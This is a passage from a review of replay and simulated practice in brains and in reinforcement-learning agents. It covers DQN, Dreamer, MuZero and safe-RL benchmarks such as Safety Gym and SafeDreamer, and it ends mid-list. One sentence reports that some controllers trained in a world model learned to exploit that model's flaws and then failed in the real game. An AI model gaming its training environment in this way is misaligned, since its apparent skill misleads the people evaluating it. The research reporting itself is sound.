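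Wise, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Model-based aversive learning in humans is supported by preferential task state reactivation*, tested 28 people with electric shocks. The task had 14 pictures arranged in four routes. Two routes ended in pictures whose risk of a shock changed over time, and participants saw the outcome each time they took one. The other two, which came up on 28% of trials, led through different pictures to the same endings, but participants never saw those outcomes. They knew they would receive the shocks from these routes at the end. To choose well on these routes, they had to work out the danger from what they had learned on the others, which in this report's terms means using a world model.

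Participants had six seconds to plan each choice. They replayed the routes in forward order, most strongly about 1.6 seconds in, but did not replay the chosen route significantly more or less than the rejected one. On trials with hidden outcomes, participants who relied more on inference showed stronger activity for the ending they went on to choose, which was usually the safer one. Wu's rats, by contrast, replayed the path to the shock. Wise and colleagues suggest that the tasks may explain the difference, because their participants planned deliberately while the rats reacted to a threat as they moved around.

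After an outcome, participants' brains showed activity for the ending they had not chosen. From about 0.6 seconds after the outcome, reverse replay was stronger when the outcome was a shock than when it was safe. This fits the idea that replay carries information about a bad outcome back to earlier steps, but the replay was no stronger for the route that had led to the shock than for the other route.

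Participants who used inference more tended to receive fewer shocks, but the correlation was weak (−0.32) and not statistically significant. Wise and colleagues note that their task can't separate danger from choice, because people avoided a route precisely when they thought it dangerous. Their measure also subtracts one direction of replay from the other, so it shows only which direction dominates.

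McFadyen, Liu and Dolan asked whether people replay a danger before they take a risk. According to Medical Xpress' *Replaying outcomes in the brain could predict whether we approach or avoid* (2023), 25 participants played for points that earned them bonus money, with no shocks. The game had two paths of three pictures each, one mostly good and one mostly bad. Players could stay out and receive one point for certain, or go in and land on either path, with known odds. For example, with a 70% chance of winning five points and a 30% chance of losing five, going in is worth two points on average, so a player should take the risk.

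Players who went on to stay out tended to replay the path to the reward they were giving up, and players who went on to take the risk tended to replay the path to the loss. McFadyen described this as playing out the worst case, which for someone who stays out is a missed reward.

After replaying a dangerous path, a rat turned back but people went ahead. This complicates using such activity as a warning sign, in a brain or a machine, because an agent may represent a hazard, reach it in rehearsal and even recognise it as harmful, and still decide that the risk is worth taking. Both human studies are also correlational.

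### Interrupting replay

Experimenters test whether replay has an effect by preventing it, usually by detecting a ripple as it begins and cutting it short with a small electrical pulse. *The Role of Hippocampal Replay in Memory and Planning*, a 2018 review, describes an experiment in which rats learned which arms of an eight-arm maze contained food. The experimenters interrupted ripples in some of the rats as they slept after training. Control rats received pulses outside the ripples, so any harm from the pulses would have affected both groups. The rats with interrupted ripples learned more slowly and performed consistently worse.

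This is good evidence that ripples in sleep help rats learn where food is. But the pulse disrupts everything that happens during the ripple, so its effect on replay is inferred. A review of two such experiments calls the link between replay and memory "compelling, albeit incomplete".

Clawson, Pickup and colleagues (2021), in *Causal role for sleep-dependent reactivation of learning-activated sensory ensembles for fear memory*, taught mice to fear a visual cue. Neurons in the visual cortex that had responded to the cue became active again during sleep. When the experimenters used light to silence these neurons during sleep, the mice did not consolidate the fear memory normally. This shows that reactivation during sleep helps an animal keep a fear it has already learned. The experiment tested reactivation in the visual cortex, not the replay of an ordered path in the hippocampus.

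*Learning, sleep replay and consolidation of contextual fear memories* (2026) uses a computer model to suggest how the brain might replay fear memories during sleep. The simulated hippocampus stores the animal's location quickly, while the simulated cortex stores it slowly. The simulated amygdala, a region involved in fear, stores a memory only when an unexpected shock arrives. Connections formed at that moment let all three regions replay the event together in simulated sleep.

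The evidence is less consistent for replay in waking animals, the kind that Wu and colleagues recorded. Jadhav and colleagues (2012) interrupted ripples while rats were learning to alternate between the arms of a maze, and the rats learned less well. But *Disruption of awake sharp-wave ripples does not affect memorization of locations* (2024) reports no such effect in tasks where animals repeatedly had to learn new places. Waking replay may matter for only some kinds of choice, or it may act too slowly for such a test to detect. None of these experiments tested Wu's result directly by interrupting replay while a rat hesitated in front of a shock zone.

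### Which memories are worth replaying

A rat can't replay everything it has experienced. Mattar and Daw (2018), in *Prioritized memory access explains planning and hippocampal replay*, worked out which memories an ideal learner would replay first. Their learner gives each memory a priority, which is the product of two numbers:

priority = gain × need.

*Gain* is how much better the animal would choose in a situation after replaying the memory. Let π be the probability of choosing each action a, before or after the replay, and let Q be the value of that action according to the updated estimates. Then

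gain = Σ [π_after(a) − π_before(a)] × Q_after(a),

where the sum runs over all available actions. *Need* is how often the animal can expect to be in that situation, with later visits discounted:

need = P(there now) + γ P(there after one step) + γ² P(there after two steps) + …

Suppose a rat expects the right arm of a fork to be worth 5 and the left arm to be worth 4, so it always goes right. It has just received a shock at the end of the right arm. If it replays the step from the fork into that arm, its estimate for going right falls to −5 and it will choose left. The gain is 4 − (−5), or 9. If γ is 0.9 and the rat is sure to reach the fork in two steps and visit it only once, the need is 0.9², or 0.81. The table compares this memory with two others.

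| Memory | Gain | Need | Priority |
|---|---|---|---|
| The fork ahead, where the rat still prefers the arm with the shock | 9 | 0.81 | 7.29 |
| A fork with a far worse danger, which the rat has a 1% chance of reaching in two steps | 100 | 0.0081 | 0.81 |
| A fork ahead where the rat already avoids the dangerous arm | 0 | 0.81 | 0 |

The rat replays the ordinary shock first, and would replay the far worse danger before it only if that danger's gain were above 900. The dangerous arm that the rat already avoids has zero priority, however bad the danger is, because replaying it would not change what the rat does.

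The account explains why replay runs in both directions. After a surprising outcome, the gain is highest for the step just before it. Once the rat has updated that step, the gain is highest for the step before that, so replay runs backward along the route. Before a run, the need is highest for the places just ahead, which produces forward replay. Mattar and Daw's simulated animals showed both patterns. Wu's result also fits if the rats, which had preferred the dark end, were still inclined to walk on when they stopped.

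It is less clear whether the account describes what brains compute. An animal could not know how much it would gain from a replay without already knowing the replay's result, so its brain could only approximate the calculation. Engineers face the same difficulty with machines and often rank memories by how surprising they were instead.

An ideal learner of this kind practices what is likely to help soonest, so it is not especially cautious and may take a long time to rehearse an unlikely catastrophe. Whether that is sensible depends on how likely and how grave the harm is. If the harm is grave enough, the gain will make up for a low need, but only if the animal already has some idea of how grave it is.

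### Rare events in a noisy network

Mattar and Daw's learner chooses what to replay, but a brain at rest may have less control, and its replay may follow whichever connections are strongest. *Neural noise enables accurate internal simulation of rare events* (Zhang, Herman and Chao, 2026) uses a computer model to examine how often rare events would appear in such replay.

Zhang and colleagues use an artificial world that consists of a loop of events. Some events belong to closely connected groups, where the sequence stays for a long time, and others form chains that it passes straight through. One version has 20 common and 20 rare events, and the rare ones make up 10% of all occurrences. A network with one unit per event receives a random sequence of 6,000 steps. It stores how common each event is and how much more often than chance one event follows another. The researchers then fix these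 values, remove the input, and let the network run by itself for 30 simulated seconds.

Without noise, the network always moves to whichever event has the most support, and soon repeats the same cycle. This can go wrong in two ways:

- One network followed only the strongest connection at each step. It skipped many common events, so the rare ones took up too large a share of the replay.
- Another network never left a group of common events. It had stored a strong connection into the rare chain, but it had also learned that events in the chain were unlikely, and this was enough to tip the choice toward a common event every time.

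The second failure is more worrying for safety. The network had learned about the rare events, and someone who inspected its connections would have found them, but they never came up in rehearsal. Lin's action model, which predicted only the most likely result of each action, had a similar weakness.

Zhang and colleagues then added random noise to each unit's activity. With a moderate amount of noise, the network sometimes took a weaker connection, and both errors shrank. When rare events made up 20% of the total, the best noise level brought their share in replay to within about 1.4 percentage points of the true figure. Too much noise obscured what the network had learned. In a further check with 27 settings, the error ranged from 4 to 42 percentage points without noise and never exceeded 2.2 with the best noise level for each setting.

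The paper's opening illustration shows a child who is nearly hit by a car, replays the near miss in sleep and is more careful at the crossing the next day. The model covers only part of this sequence. The network's connections stayed fixed during replay, so it learned nothing then, and it cannot act and does not represent harm. The model defines rare events only by how often they occur. Zhang and colleagues say they plan to add importance or reward, and they present the idea that noisy replay might improve learning as a prediction to test.

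The rare events were also not very rare, since each came up about 13 times in training even in the hardest version. Noise cannot make the network replay an event it has no unit for, such as a fall that has never happened. The researchers found the best noise level by comparing replay with the true frequencies, which a brain could not do, although the model works across a range of levels. Even perfectly faithful replay would seldom show a truly rare event, so an agent may do better to deliberately replay such events more often than they occur, as importance sampling does.

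### Do dreams rehearse threats?

In *The Reinterpretation of Dreams* (2000), the Finnish psychologist Antti Revonsuo proposed that human dreams over-represent danger because dreaming evolved to simulate threats. Early humans lived short lives among predators, hostile strangers and other dangers. In his view, those who practised recognising and escaping such threats in their sleep, without risking injury, would have survived more often and had more children. The theory predicts that dreams contain many threats, that dreamers respond to them sensibly, and that real danger makes threatening dreams more common.

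Zadra, Desjardins and Marcotte (2006) tested the first two predictions on 212 recurrent dreams. Two thirds of the dreams contained at least one threat, usually aimed at the dreamer, and dreamers tended to defend themselves or escape in ways that would make sense in waking life. But fewer than 15% showed a realistic situation in which survival or reproduction was at stake. Recurrent dreams may be unusually frightening, so these figures may not apply to dreams in general.

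Studies conflict on whether people who live with real danger have more threatening dreams. Valli and colleagues (2005) compared severely traumatised Kurdish children with less traumatised Kurdish children and non-traumatised Finnish children. The severely traumatised children reported more dreams, and their dreams contained more threats and worse ones, as Revonsuo's theory predicts. Malcolm-Smith and colleagues (2008) found the opposite pattern in adults when they compared 208 people in a high-crime part of South Africa with 116 people in a safer part of Wales. The South Africans had more recent experience of life-threatening events but reported fewer threatening dreams. Across both groups, fewer than 20% of dreams involved a threat to survival and the dreamer escaped in fewer than 2%, so dreams would give most people very little practice at escaping.

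The studies differ in their participants and in their definitions of a threat, which may explain part of the disagreement. A larger difficulty is that they all count what dreams contain, while the theory is about how dreams help the dreamer afterwards.

Arnulf and colleagues (2014) came closer to measuring a benefit by surveying 719 students who had taken a competitive entrance exam for medical school. About 60% had dreamed of the exam the night before, and in most of those dreams something went wrong, such as arriving late or forgetting the answers. Students who reported dreaming of the exam that night did better on average. How often students had dreamed about the exam during the term also predicted their results, but the correlation was only 0.1, which accounts for about 1% of the variation in results. Students who cared more about the exam may have both dreamed about it more and studied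 harder.

It is hard to show from dream reports that rehearsal improves survival. A frightened person may have more threatening dreams and also take more care when awake, even if the dreams contribute nothing. Reports are also a biased sample, since people forget most dreams and are more likely to remember one that woke them. People who died of a danger can't report whether they had dreamed of it. Dream reports also don't record hippocampal replay, so evidence that ripples in sleep help rats learn a maze does not show that nightmares help people escape attackers. A direct test would have to change what people dream about without changing what they think about when awake, and then measure how well they deal with a danger they have not met before.

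## Experiments on whether replay and simulated practice improve skill

Researchers can easily test whether replay helps a learning agent by training it again without replay, keeping everything else the same, and comparing the scores. They can't run the equivalent test on people, because they can't switch off dreams without changing the rest of sleep.

### Learning from a shuffled memory

The best-known test of this kind used the deep Q-network (DQN), which DeepMind published in 2015. DQN learned to play 49 Atari games from the screen image and the score. *Revisiting Fundamentals of Experience Replay* (2020) describes it as a combination of a neural network and Q-learning, the update in step 2 of the Dyna loop. There are too many possible screens to list in a table, so the network computes the estimate Q(x, a) from the image.

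DQN keeps its latest million experiences in a *replay buffer*. After every fourth action, it draws 32 of them at random and adjusts the network to fit them better. It draws each experience about eight times before a newer one overwrites it.

The draws are random because consecutive experiences are so alike. Suppose the delivery robot spends a whole morning in one long corridor. If its network learns from the morning's records in order, it keeps changing the same connections to fit the corridor and may lose what it learned about the staircase. Researchers call this *catastrophic forgetting*. According to Hayes, Krishnan and colleagues (2021) in *Replay in Deep Learning*, it happens because a network learns by changing its weights, the strengths of its connections, and some of those weights hold earlier skills. Mixing old records with new ones helps preserve those skills. Random draws also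 weaken a feedback loop in which a network that currently tends to steer left produces mostly records of left turns and then learns only from those.

DQN's developers ran an *ablation*, an experiment that removes one component to measure its effect. They trained the agent on five games for 10 million frames each, with and without replay.

| Game | Score with replay | Score without replay |
|---|---|---|
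| Breakout | 316.8 | 10.2 |
| Enduro | 1,006.3 | 141.9 |
| River Raid | 7,446.6 | 2,867.7 |
| Seaquest | 2,894.4 | 1,003.0 |
| Space Invaders | 1,088.9 | 373.2 |

Replay multiplied the score by 2.6 in River Raid and by 31 in Breakout. Five games is a small sample, but the effect was large in all of them.

Like Lin's agents, DQN loses its records of old dangers as newer records replace them. A robot that makes ten decisions a second would lose the record of its slip beside the staircase after about 28 hours of driving.

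### Replaying surprises and relabelling failures

Random draws treat all records as equally useful. *Prioritised replay*, which Schaul and colleagues introduced in 2015, favours the ones that surprised the agent. The surprise δ is the bracketed term in the Q-learning update, the gap between the agent's estimate and what it then saw. The probability of drawing record i is

P(i) = |δ_i|^α / Σ |δ_k|^α,

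where the sum runs over the whole buffer. Setting α to 0 gives uniform draws, and raising it concentrates them on the surprises. Suppose one record in a buffer of 10,000 has a surprise of 10 and the rest have 0.1. With α = 0.6, the unusual record comes up about once in 630 draws instead of once in 10,000. This makes rare events look commoner than they are, so the method gives such records a smaller weight in each update, the same kind of correction that importance sampling uses.

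DQN scored higher with prioritised replay than with uniform replay on 41 of 49 games. A later agent, Rainbow, added six improvements to DQN, including prioritised replay. When its developers removed the improvements one at a time, removing prioritised replay caused one of the two largest drops in median score.

However, these surprises are about reward. When the robot slid toward the stairs and still delivered its parcel, it got the reward it expected. Its δ was probably near zero, so prioritised replay would rarely revisit the near miss. Some safety researchers instead bias replay toward bad outcomes, as the next section describes.

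*Hindsight replay* lets agents that receive a goal as part of their input learn from failures. Suppose the robot sets out for room 12 but ends up in room 9. Its reward is 0, and if it has never found room 12, it has only zeros to learn from. Hindsight replay stores the trip a second time with room 9 as the goal, so the trip counts as a success. The robot learns from many such trips how to reach rooms in general, including room 12.

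Andrychowicz and colleagues (2017) tested hindsight replay on a row of switches. The agent had to produce a given pattern by flipping one switch at a time, and got no sign of progress until the pattern was complete. DQN alone could solve the task with up to 13 switches, but with hindsight replay it could solve it with 50, which have more than a thousand trillion possible patterns.

Hindsight replay can relabel a harmful outcome as a success. If a robot falls down the stairs, for example, replay can store the fall as a successful trip to the floor below. Scoring harm separately from reward guards against this, because changing the goal changes the reward but not the harm score.

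### Training inside a learned game

David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber's 2018 agent practiced only in a simulation of a level of the video game Doom, in which monsters throw fireballs across a room. The agent scores one point for each time step it survives, with a maximum of 2,100.

An agent that moved at random first played 10,000 episodes to collect data. One network learned to compress each frame into 64 numbers. A second network learned to use these numbers and the agent's action to predict the next frame's numbers and whether the agent was about to die. Together, the two networks formed a simulation of the game. An evolutionary search then tested many small controllers in it and kept the ones that survived longest.

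Ha and Schmidhuber's best controller had never played the actual game before being tested on it. It survived an average of 1,092 steps, compared with 210 for a random player and a target of 750.

The random player's data was enough in this game because even an unskilled player sees plenty of fireballs. In a game where the important events come only after an hour of competent play, an agent has to collect new data as it improves.

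### How Dreamer practises

Dreamer, a series of agents that Danijar Hafner and colleagues began in 2019, does this continually. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2023) describes the third version, DreamerV3.

1. **Encode.** A network turns the current image x into a compact code z. A second network tries to redraw the image from the model's internal state, and its errors show what the code has left out.
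2. **Predict.** The model keeps a running memory h, which it computes from the previous memory, code and action. From h alone it guesses the next code before seeing the next image, and training brings the guess closer to the code that the image then produces. The model also predicts the reward r and a flag c, which is 1 if the episode continues and 0 if it ends.
3. **Practise.** Starting from situations in the replay buffer, the policy chooses actions and the model predicts their results for 16 steps. It predicts only codes, which is much cheaper than drawing pictures.
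4. **Evaluate.** A network called the critic estimates the value v of each predicted situation, meaning the total future reward to expect from it. The policy learns to choose actions that lead to high returns.
5. **Act.** The policy plays in the real environment without looking ahead, and its new experiences go into the buffer. All five steps repeat throughout training.

The return at each step of a rollout is

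R_t = r_t + γ c_t [(1 − λ) v_t + λ R_{t+1}].

The setting λ, between 0 and 1, determines how much the return relies on the rest of the rollout and how much on the critic. At the last step, the critic's estimate replaces all later rewards, so a policy can learn from 16-step rollouts to pursue rewards that are thousands of steps away.

Dreamer is a version of Dyna with neural networks in place of tables. Hafner and colleagues ran a test similar to Sutton's comparison of k, varying the number of learning updates for each real step on two tasks. With more updates, the agent needed fewer real steps to learn.

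### From a walking robot to Minecraft

In *DayDreamer*, Wu, Escontrela and colleagues (2022) ran Dreamer on four physical robots without an engineered simulator. A four-legged robot that started on its back learned to roll over in about 5 minutes, to stand some 20 minutes later and to walk after about an hour. In the same time, a standard method without a world model learned only to roll over. After eight hours of learning, a robot arm moved 2.5 balls a minute from one bin to another, while two methods without world models learned only to pick up a ball and drop it back into the same bin.

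DreamerV3 used the same settings for more than 150 tasks. On 30 three-dimensional tasks, it scored higher after 100 million frames than two earlier agents had after a billion. With two hours of play on each of 26 Atari games, it beat every comparable method except EfficientZero.

DreamerV3's most famous result came from Minecraft, a game set in a new random world each time. To obtain a diamond, a player has to collect or make a series of 12 items, which takes an experienced person about 20 minutes. Every DreamerV3 agent that Hafner and colleagues trained found at least one diamond within 100 million steps, or about 1,400 hours of play, without human examples. However, *TransDreamerV3* (2025) notes that DreamerV3 solves the task only occasionally, and suggests that a lack of long-term memory may be the cause.

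*Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, 2025) describes Dreamer 4, an agent that learned from 2,541 hours of recorded human play without playing the game itself during training. Its world model first learned to predict the recordings. The agent then learned to imitate the players and to predict which actions earn rewards. In the last phase, the policy practised in rollouts that the world model generated from recorded scenes, with a penalty for straying too far from the imitated behaviour.

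Half of the training data consisted of stretches of play in which someone completed one of the tasks. Hafner and colleagues excluded those stretches from the world model's training at this stage, because a model trained mostly on successful attempts tends to predict success too often.

They then tested the agent in 1,000 episodes of 60 minutes each. It made a stone pickaxe in more than 90% of them and an iron pickaxe in 29%, and it found a diamond in 0.7%. An imitation agent built on Gemma 3, a large vision-language model, made an iron pickaxe in 11%. OpenAI's earlier agent, VPT, rarely got past making sticks, although it had learned from about a hundred times as much video.

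Comparing Dreamer 4 before and after its last training phase best isolates the effect of simulated practice, because both versions share the same data and world model. Practice in rollouts raised success rates and made the agent faster, and it helped most with the hardest items.

Hafner and colleagues also let a person play inside the world model. The person could complete 14 of 16 set tasks, such as building a wall or riding a boat, compared with 5 in the best earlier model. But objects in the player's inventory sometimes change for no reason. The model's memory also covers only 9.6 seconds, so a monster that has been out of sight for ten seconds may be missing from the rest of the rollout.

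### Good players with poor models

Lu, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong*, tested whether skilled agents contain accurate simulators, using five agents of the Dyna type. They trained each agent to play Pong, a simple table-tennis game with scores from −21 to 21. They then froze its world model, trained a new policy from scratch inside it, and tested that policy in the real game.

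| Agent | Score of the original agent | Score of a new policy trained in its frozen model |
|---|---|---|
| DreamerV3 | −5.5 | −20.9 |
| DIAMOND | 19.7 | −9.6 |
| TWISTER | 17.7 | −13.3 |
| Simulus | 20.8 | −11.6 |
| STORM | 18.7 | −21.0 |

Four of the five agents played very well, but none of their models could be used to train a competent new policy. When Lu and colleagues had an independent player try the models, the ball vanished or reversed direction in mid-air, and in one model the paddle stopped responding to commands. They used only one training run per agent, but repeated the comparison for four of the agents on 26 Atari games. For each agent, the new policy did worse in at least 22 of the games.

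Lu and colleagues suggest that the model may only need to be accurate about what the current policy is likely to do next, because new real experience keeps correcting it as the policy changes. A new policy starts by playing badly, and the final model may no longer be accurate about bad play. To test this explanation, they froze the models partway through training while the policies went on learning. Of the five agents, two clearly got worse, one was slightly affected, one was unaffected, and one showed no clear pattern, so the explanation is at best partly right.

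An agent's skill is therefore weak evidence that its world model will be accurate enough to test the safety of a different policy, or of the same policy after something has gone wrong. However, Ha and Schmidhuber's agent and Dreamer 4 both did well after training in frozen models. It probably helped that Dreamer 4's model had learned from people of varying ability, and from over a thousand times as much play as the Pong models.

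The ball may vanish because the models learn partly by redrawing the screen, and it covers so few pixels that leaving it out barely increases the usual measure of error. Lu and colleagues added an extra penalty for errors in the area around the ball. In a separate test that trained the models on the same recorded play, this raised the new policies' scores by 6 to 12 points for four of the five agents. All of them still lost on average. The remedy also requires someone to know in advance that the ball is important, which is impossible for an unforeseen hazard.

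How accurate a world model has to be depends on its use. *Dream to Remember* (2026) uses world models to help robot arms learn new tasks without forgetting old ones. One of these models often failed to produce a complete, successful attempt at a task, but it was good enough for rehearsing skills the robot already had. Learning a new task in simulated rollouts required a more faithful model.

### MuZero's narrower model

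DeepMind's MuZero, from 2019, encodes the current situation as a list of numbers and predicts how each possible action would change them. For each predicted situation, it estimates the reward, the value and the move that a good player would choose. It trains its model only to get these three estimates right, not to redraw the screen. Before each move, it searches through many sequences of actions. In their survey *World Models*, Zidan, Pan and colleagues (2026) report that MuZero achieved superhuman performance in several difficult domains without being told the rules.

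The design saves a great deal of effort because the model doesn't have to predict irrelevant details, such as the grain of a Go board. But as Wang and colleagues warn, a model trained to predict reward may lose information about what makes an action safe. Suppose the delivery robot has crossed the landing 200 times when it was wet and 2,000 times when it was dry, always slowly and with a light load, and has delivered the parcel every time. Wet and dry floors have led to the same rewards, values and best moves, so nothing in MuZero's training requires the model to distinguish them. When a heavy load makes the wet floor dangerous, the planner may have no record that the floor is wet.

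Dreamer's model is more likely to keep the difference, because it has to redraw the shine on the tiles. *MuDreamer* (2024) describes how redrawing forces all the information in an observation through the model's internal state. Redrawing also helped skill. When Hafner and colleagues prevented either reward prediction or redrawing from shaping DreamerV3's codes, performance fell more without redrawing.

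Neither design reliably represents hazards. A model like MuZero's can leave out anything that has not yet affected reward, and Dreamer's can leave out anything that takes up little of the image, such as the ball in Pong. Engineers could also train MuZero's model to predict a safety penalty, which would help with harms that appear in its data. But if the robot has never fallen, the penalty is zero on both floors, and the model can still treat the two as the same.

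### Whether varied practice carries over

Ha and Schmidhuber varied their simulated game through a setting called the temperature, τ, which controlled how random the model's predictions were. They trained controllers at five temperatures and tested each controller in the actual game.

| Temperature τ | Average score in the model | Average score in the game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 | 193 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 | 196 |
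| 1.00 | 1,145 | 868 |
| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 |
| 1.30 | 732 | 753 |

At low temperatures, which made the model less random, the controllers were almost perfect in the model but no better than random players in the real game. They had learned to exploit flaws in the model, which a later section covers. Raising the temperature made practice harder and improved scores in the real game, but at 1.30 those scores fell. Ha and Schmidhuber could find the best temperature only by testing in the real game, which is a problem when a failed test could cause harm, such as a fall down the stairs.

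Engineers who train robots in hand-built simulators use the same idea and call it *domain randomisation*. In 2018 OpenAI trained a policy in simulation to turn a block in a robot hand, while varying friction, weights, sizes and delays. On the physical hand, the policy completed a median of 13 turns in a row before failing, compared with zero for a policy trained without the variations. Training with the variations took roughly 100 years of simulated experience instead of 3.

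A small variation in simulated practice can be enough to make a skill transfer to a physical robot, if it is the right variation. Andrychowicz and colleagues used hindsight replay to train a simulated arm to pick up a box, but the policy worked in only 2 of 5 trials on a physical arm. In simulation, it had always received the box's exact position. After they retrained it with random errors of about a centimetre in that position, it worked in 5 of 5. Five trials is very few, but reliance on exact positions is a convincing explanation for the earlier failures because they changed the one thing they suspected.

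Agents sometimes need a great deal of variety in training. In ProcGen, a set of 16 video games with randomly generated levels, they had to train on as many as 10,000 different levels before they played new levels about as well as familiar ones.

In these experiments, the practice conditions were close to the test conditions. If a designer varies the grip of the robot's tyres between 50% and 100% of normal during practice, the robot should cope well at 70%. The experiments give little reason to expect that it will cope at 10%, which may be all the grip it has on a wet landing. In a small example from *DayDreamer*, Wu, Escontrela and colleagues began knocking a robot over with a pole once it could walk. Within ten minutes, the robot had learned from these pushes to withstand light ones and to get up quickly after hard ones.

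Dreamer 4 offers the most interesting evidence of transfer to a different setting. Minecraft has an ordinary landscape, the Overworld, and two very different ones, the Nether, which is full of lava, and the End. Hafner and colleagues trained a model on video from all three but gave it the players' key presses only for the Overworld video. They then measured how well it predicted the results of key presses in the other two. On two measures of image similarity, it achieved 76% and 80% of the improvement that a model gets from knowing all the key presses. So the model could apply what it had learned about actions in one place to places it knew only from watching. But a model that had seen no video of the Nether predicted it poorly. The measures also compare only images, so a prediction can score well and still be wrong about whether the player has stepped into the lava.

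### Skill and safety

In Ha and Schmidhuber's game, the score was how long the agent survived, so every gain in skill was also a gain in safety. Even so, an agent that averages 1,092 steps out of a possible 2,100 must die in at least 48% of its episodes.

Simulated practice can also make training safer. DreamerV3 learned from its own mistakes over 1,400 hours of playing Minecraft, and the walking robot learned partly by falling over, whereas Dreamer 4 made its training mistakes in simulation rather than in the game. Hafner and colleagues cite this safety benefit as a reason to study such training, because a partly trained robot can be dangerous.

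Most of these agents, though, learned to maximise a score that had little to do with harm, and some of the techniques that made them skilled ignore how bad an outcome is. DQN's developers limited rewards to between −1 and 1 so that the same settings would work for all games. Under that rule, a fall scored at −100 counts the same as a mistake scored at −1. When Dreamer 4's policy learns from a rollout, it uses only whether the result was better or worse than expected, not by how much, although the value estimates behind that comparison do reflect the size of the loss.

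In Dreamer's formula for the return, c becomes 0 when an episode ends, which removes all later rewards from the sum. Unless a designer adds a penalty, dying therefore lowers the return only by the reward the agent would otherwise have collected. If a fall ends the delivery robot's shift with five parcels still waiting, the robot loses the reward for those five. A fall after the last delivery doesn't lower its return.

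## Experiments on avoiding danger in simulated benchmarks

Researchers study harm directly in simulated tasks that return a cost as well as a reward at every step, and they publish both.

### How the benchmarks count harm

Ray, Achiam and Amodei (2019), at OpenAI, introduced Safety Gym, the best-known set of such tasks. A simulated robot moves around a floor scattered with obstacles. In the Goal task it drives to a marked circle, and a new circle then appears somewhere else. In Push it moves a box into the circle, and in Button it presses whichever button is lit. The robot incurs a cost if it enters a marked danger area, hits a pillar, touches a vase or collides with a gremlin, an object that moves on its own. In another task, Circle, the robot earns reward for driving in a circle and incurs a cost of 1 for each step outside a boundary. OpenAI no longer maintains Safety Gym, and much recent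 work uses a successor called Safety-Gymnasium.

These experiments treat the benchmark as the real world, although it is itself a simulation. The agent learns its own world model of the benchmark and runs its rollouts in that model. Collisions therefore count as harm only when they happen in the benchmark.

*SafeDreamer* (Huang, Ji and colleagues, 2023) uses three standard measures. Two are the finished agent's average reward and average cost per episode, measured over ten episodes of 1,000 steps with no further learning. The third is the cost rate, which is the total cost during training divided by the number of training steps. An agent with a cost rate of 0.01 over 2 million steps has accumulated a cost of 20,000, even if it incurs none in the last ten episodes. If the delivery robot trains in a simulator, only its behaviour afterwards matters, but if it trains in the office, the cost rate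 matters too, because its mistakes during training could hurt people on the stairs.

A low cost means little without reward, because the robot starts each episode in a safe spot and can achieve a cost of zero by never moving. Average cost also gives little information about rare disasters. An agent that incurs a cost of 200 in one episode out of a hundred and none in the rest averages 2, which would meet even a limit considered strict in this field. Ten episodes without any cost establish with 95% confidence only that fewer than about 26% of episodes involve any cost.

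### Replaying bad outcomes more often

Prioritised replay draws surprising records more often, then gives them less weight so that the agent's estimates still reflect how often events actually occurred. A designer can make an agent more cautious by leaving out this correction.

Suppose an action has a 95% chance of a +1 reward and a 5% chance of a −10 reward. Its mean reward is 0.95 − 0.50 = 0.45, so an ordinary agent prefers it to doing nothing, which has a reward of 0. A hundred typical records of the action contain 95 good outcomes and 5 bad ones. If the agent is three times as likely to draw each bad record as each good one, bad outcomes make up 15 of every 110 draws. The agent then learns a mean of (95 − 150)/110 = −0.5 and prefers doing nothing. Any factor above 1.9 would also reverse its preference.

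*Replay For Safety* (Szlak and Shamir, 2021) developed this idea for agents that keep their estimates in a table. With probability v, the agent learns from a stored record, and otherwise it takes a real step. It mostly replays actions whose rewards vary a lot. Among the rewards an action has produced, it chooses reward r with probability proportional to e^(−βr), which favours the lowest. With the experiments' settings of v = 0.5 and β = 5, the agent in the example would replay almost only the −10. If no other action had variable rewards, the learned mean would be close to 0.5 × 0.45 + 0.5 × (−10), or about −4.8.

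Szlak and Shamir prove that the agent's estimates still converge if the replay probabilities converge, although the estimates then describe a harsher world than the real one. The proof also requires the agent to keep trying every action in every situation it repeatedly visits, including driving off the staircase when it is at the top.

The experiments used two small grids to compare ordinary Q-learning with an agent that uses biased replay. In the first grid, certain moves give a reward of +100 with probability 0.6 and −100 with probability 0.4. Other moves give −1, and reaching the goal gives +150. The risky moves are worth +20 on average, so ordinary Q-learning takes them, while the agent with biased replay detours around them. The second grid has a cliff along one side. One move in ten sends the agent in a random direction, and going over the edge gives −12. Ordinary Q-learning walks along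 the edge, while the agent with biased replay keeps farther away.

An older method that gives extra weight to outcomes worse than expected found a safe path only in the grid with the ±100 moves. At the cliff, it produced some agents so pessimistic that they jumped off at once, presumably because an agent that expects to fall anyway can avoid the penalty for walking. A method that plans for the worst possible outcome succeeded only at the cliff. The experiments compare finished policies after 50,000 training episodes but do not count how often each agent fell while learning.

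Biased replay needs a bad outcome to repeat so, like prioritised replay, it would pass over the delivery robot's near miss.

In *System Design for an Integrated Lifelong Reinforcement Learning Agent for Real-Time Strategy*, Sur, Faber and colleagues (2022) tried to detect danger before the bad outcome occurs. Their agent learns a series of small tasks in the war game StarCraft II, and in a "sleep" phase it rehearses old tasks along with the current one. A danger detector, trained on the result of every battle, estimates how likely the agent is to lose from each situation, and this estimate sets the replay priority. Unlike Szlak and Shamir, who repeat the worst outcomes, Sur and colleagues aim to fill the agent's memory with safe situations, on the theory that an agent benefits from staying alive longer.

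They tested the detector on battles, and compared the agent's reward with that of an agent trained on a single task, which scores 1.

| Order of tasks | Danger detector | Final reward on all tasks | Reward on tasks not yet learned | Hours per phase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two tasks in alternation | No | 1.00 | 0.80 | 9.3 |
| Two tasks in alternation | Yes | 1.05 | 0.67 | 15.0 |
| Every task once | No | 0.95 | 0.80 | 6.9 |
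| Every task once | Yes | 0.97 | 0.77 | 14.7 |

The detector slightly raised the final reward, lowered the reward on new tasks and made each phase much longer. On the alternating tasks, a standard agent without this replay system scored 1.13, better than either version. The results don't include the number of battles or units lost, so it is unclear whether the detector made the agent safer.

### SafeDreamer's price on harm

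Replay reuses past experience, but an agent whose world model predicts safety violations can reject a plan it has never tried. SafeDreamer adds this ability to DreamerV3, and one version of it plans before each action.

1. **Predict cost.** The agent stores the cost of each real step along with the image, action and reward, and its world model learns to predict all of them. A second critic estimates the cost that will arrive after a rollout ends.
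2. **Try out plans.** From its current situation, the agent samples 500 sequences of 15 actions and runs a rollout of each.
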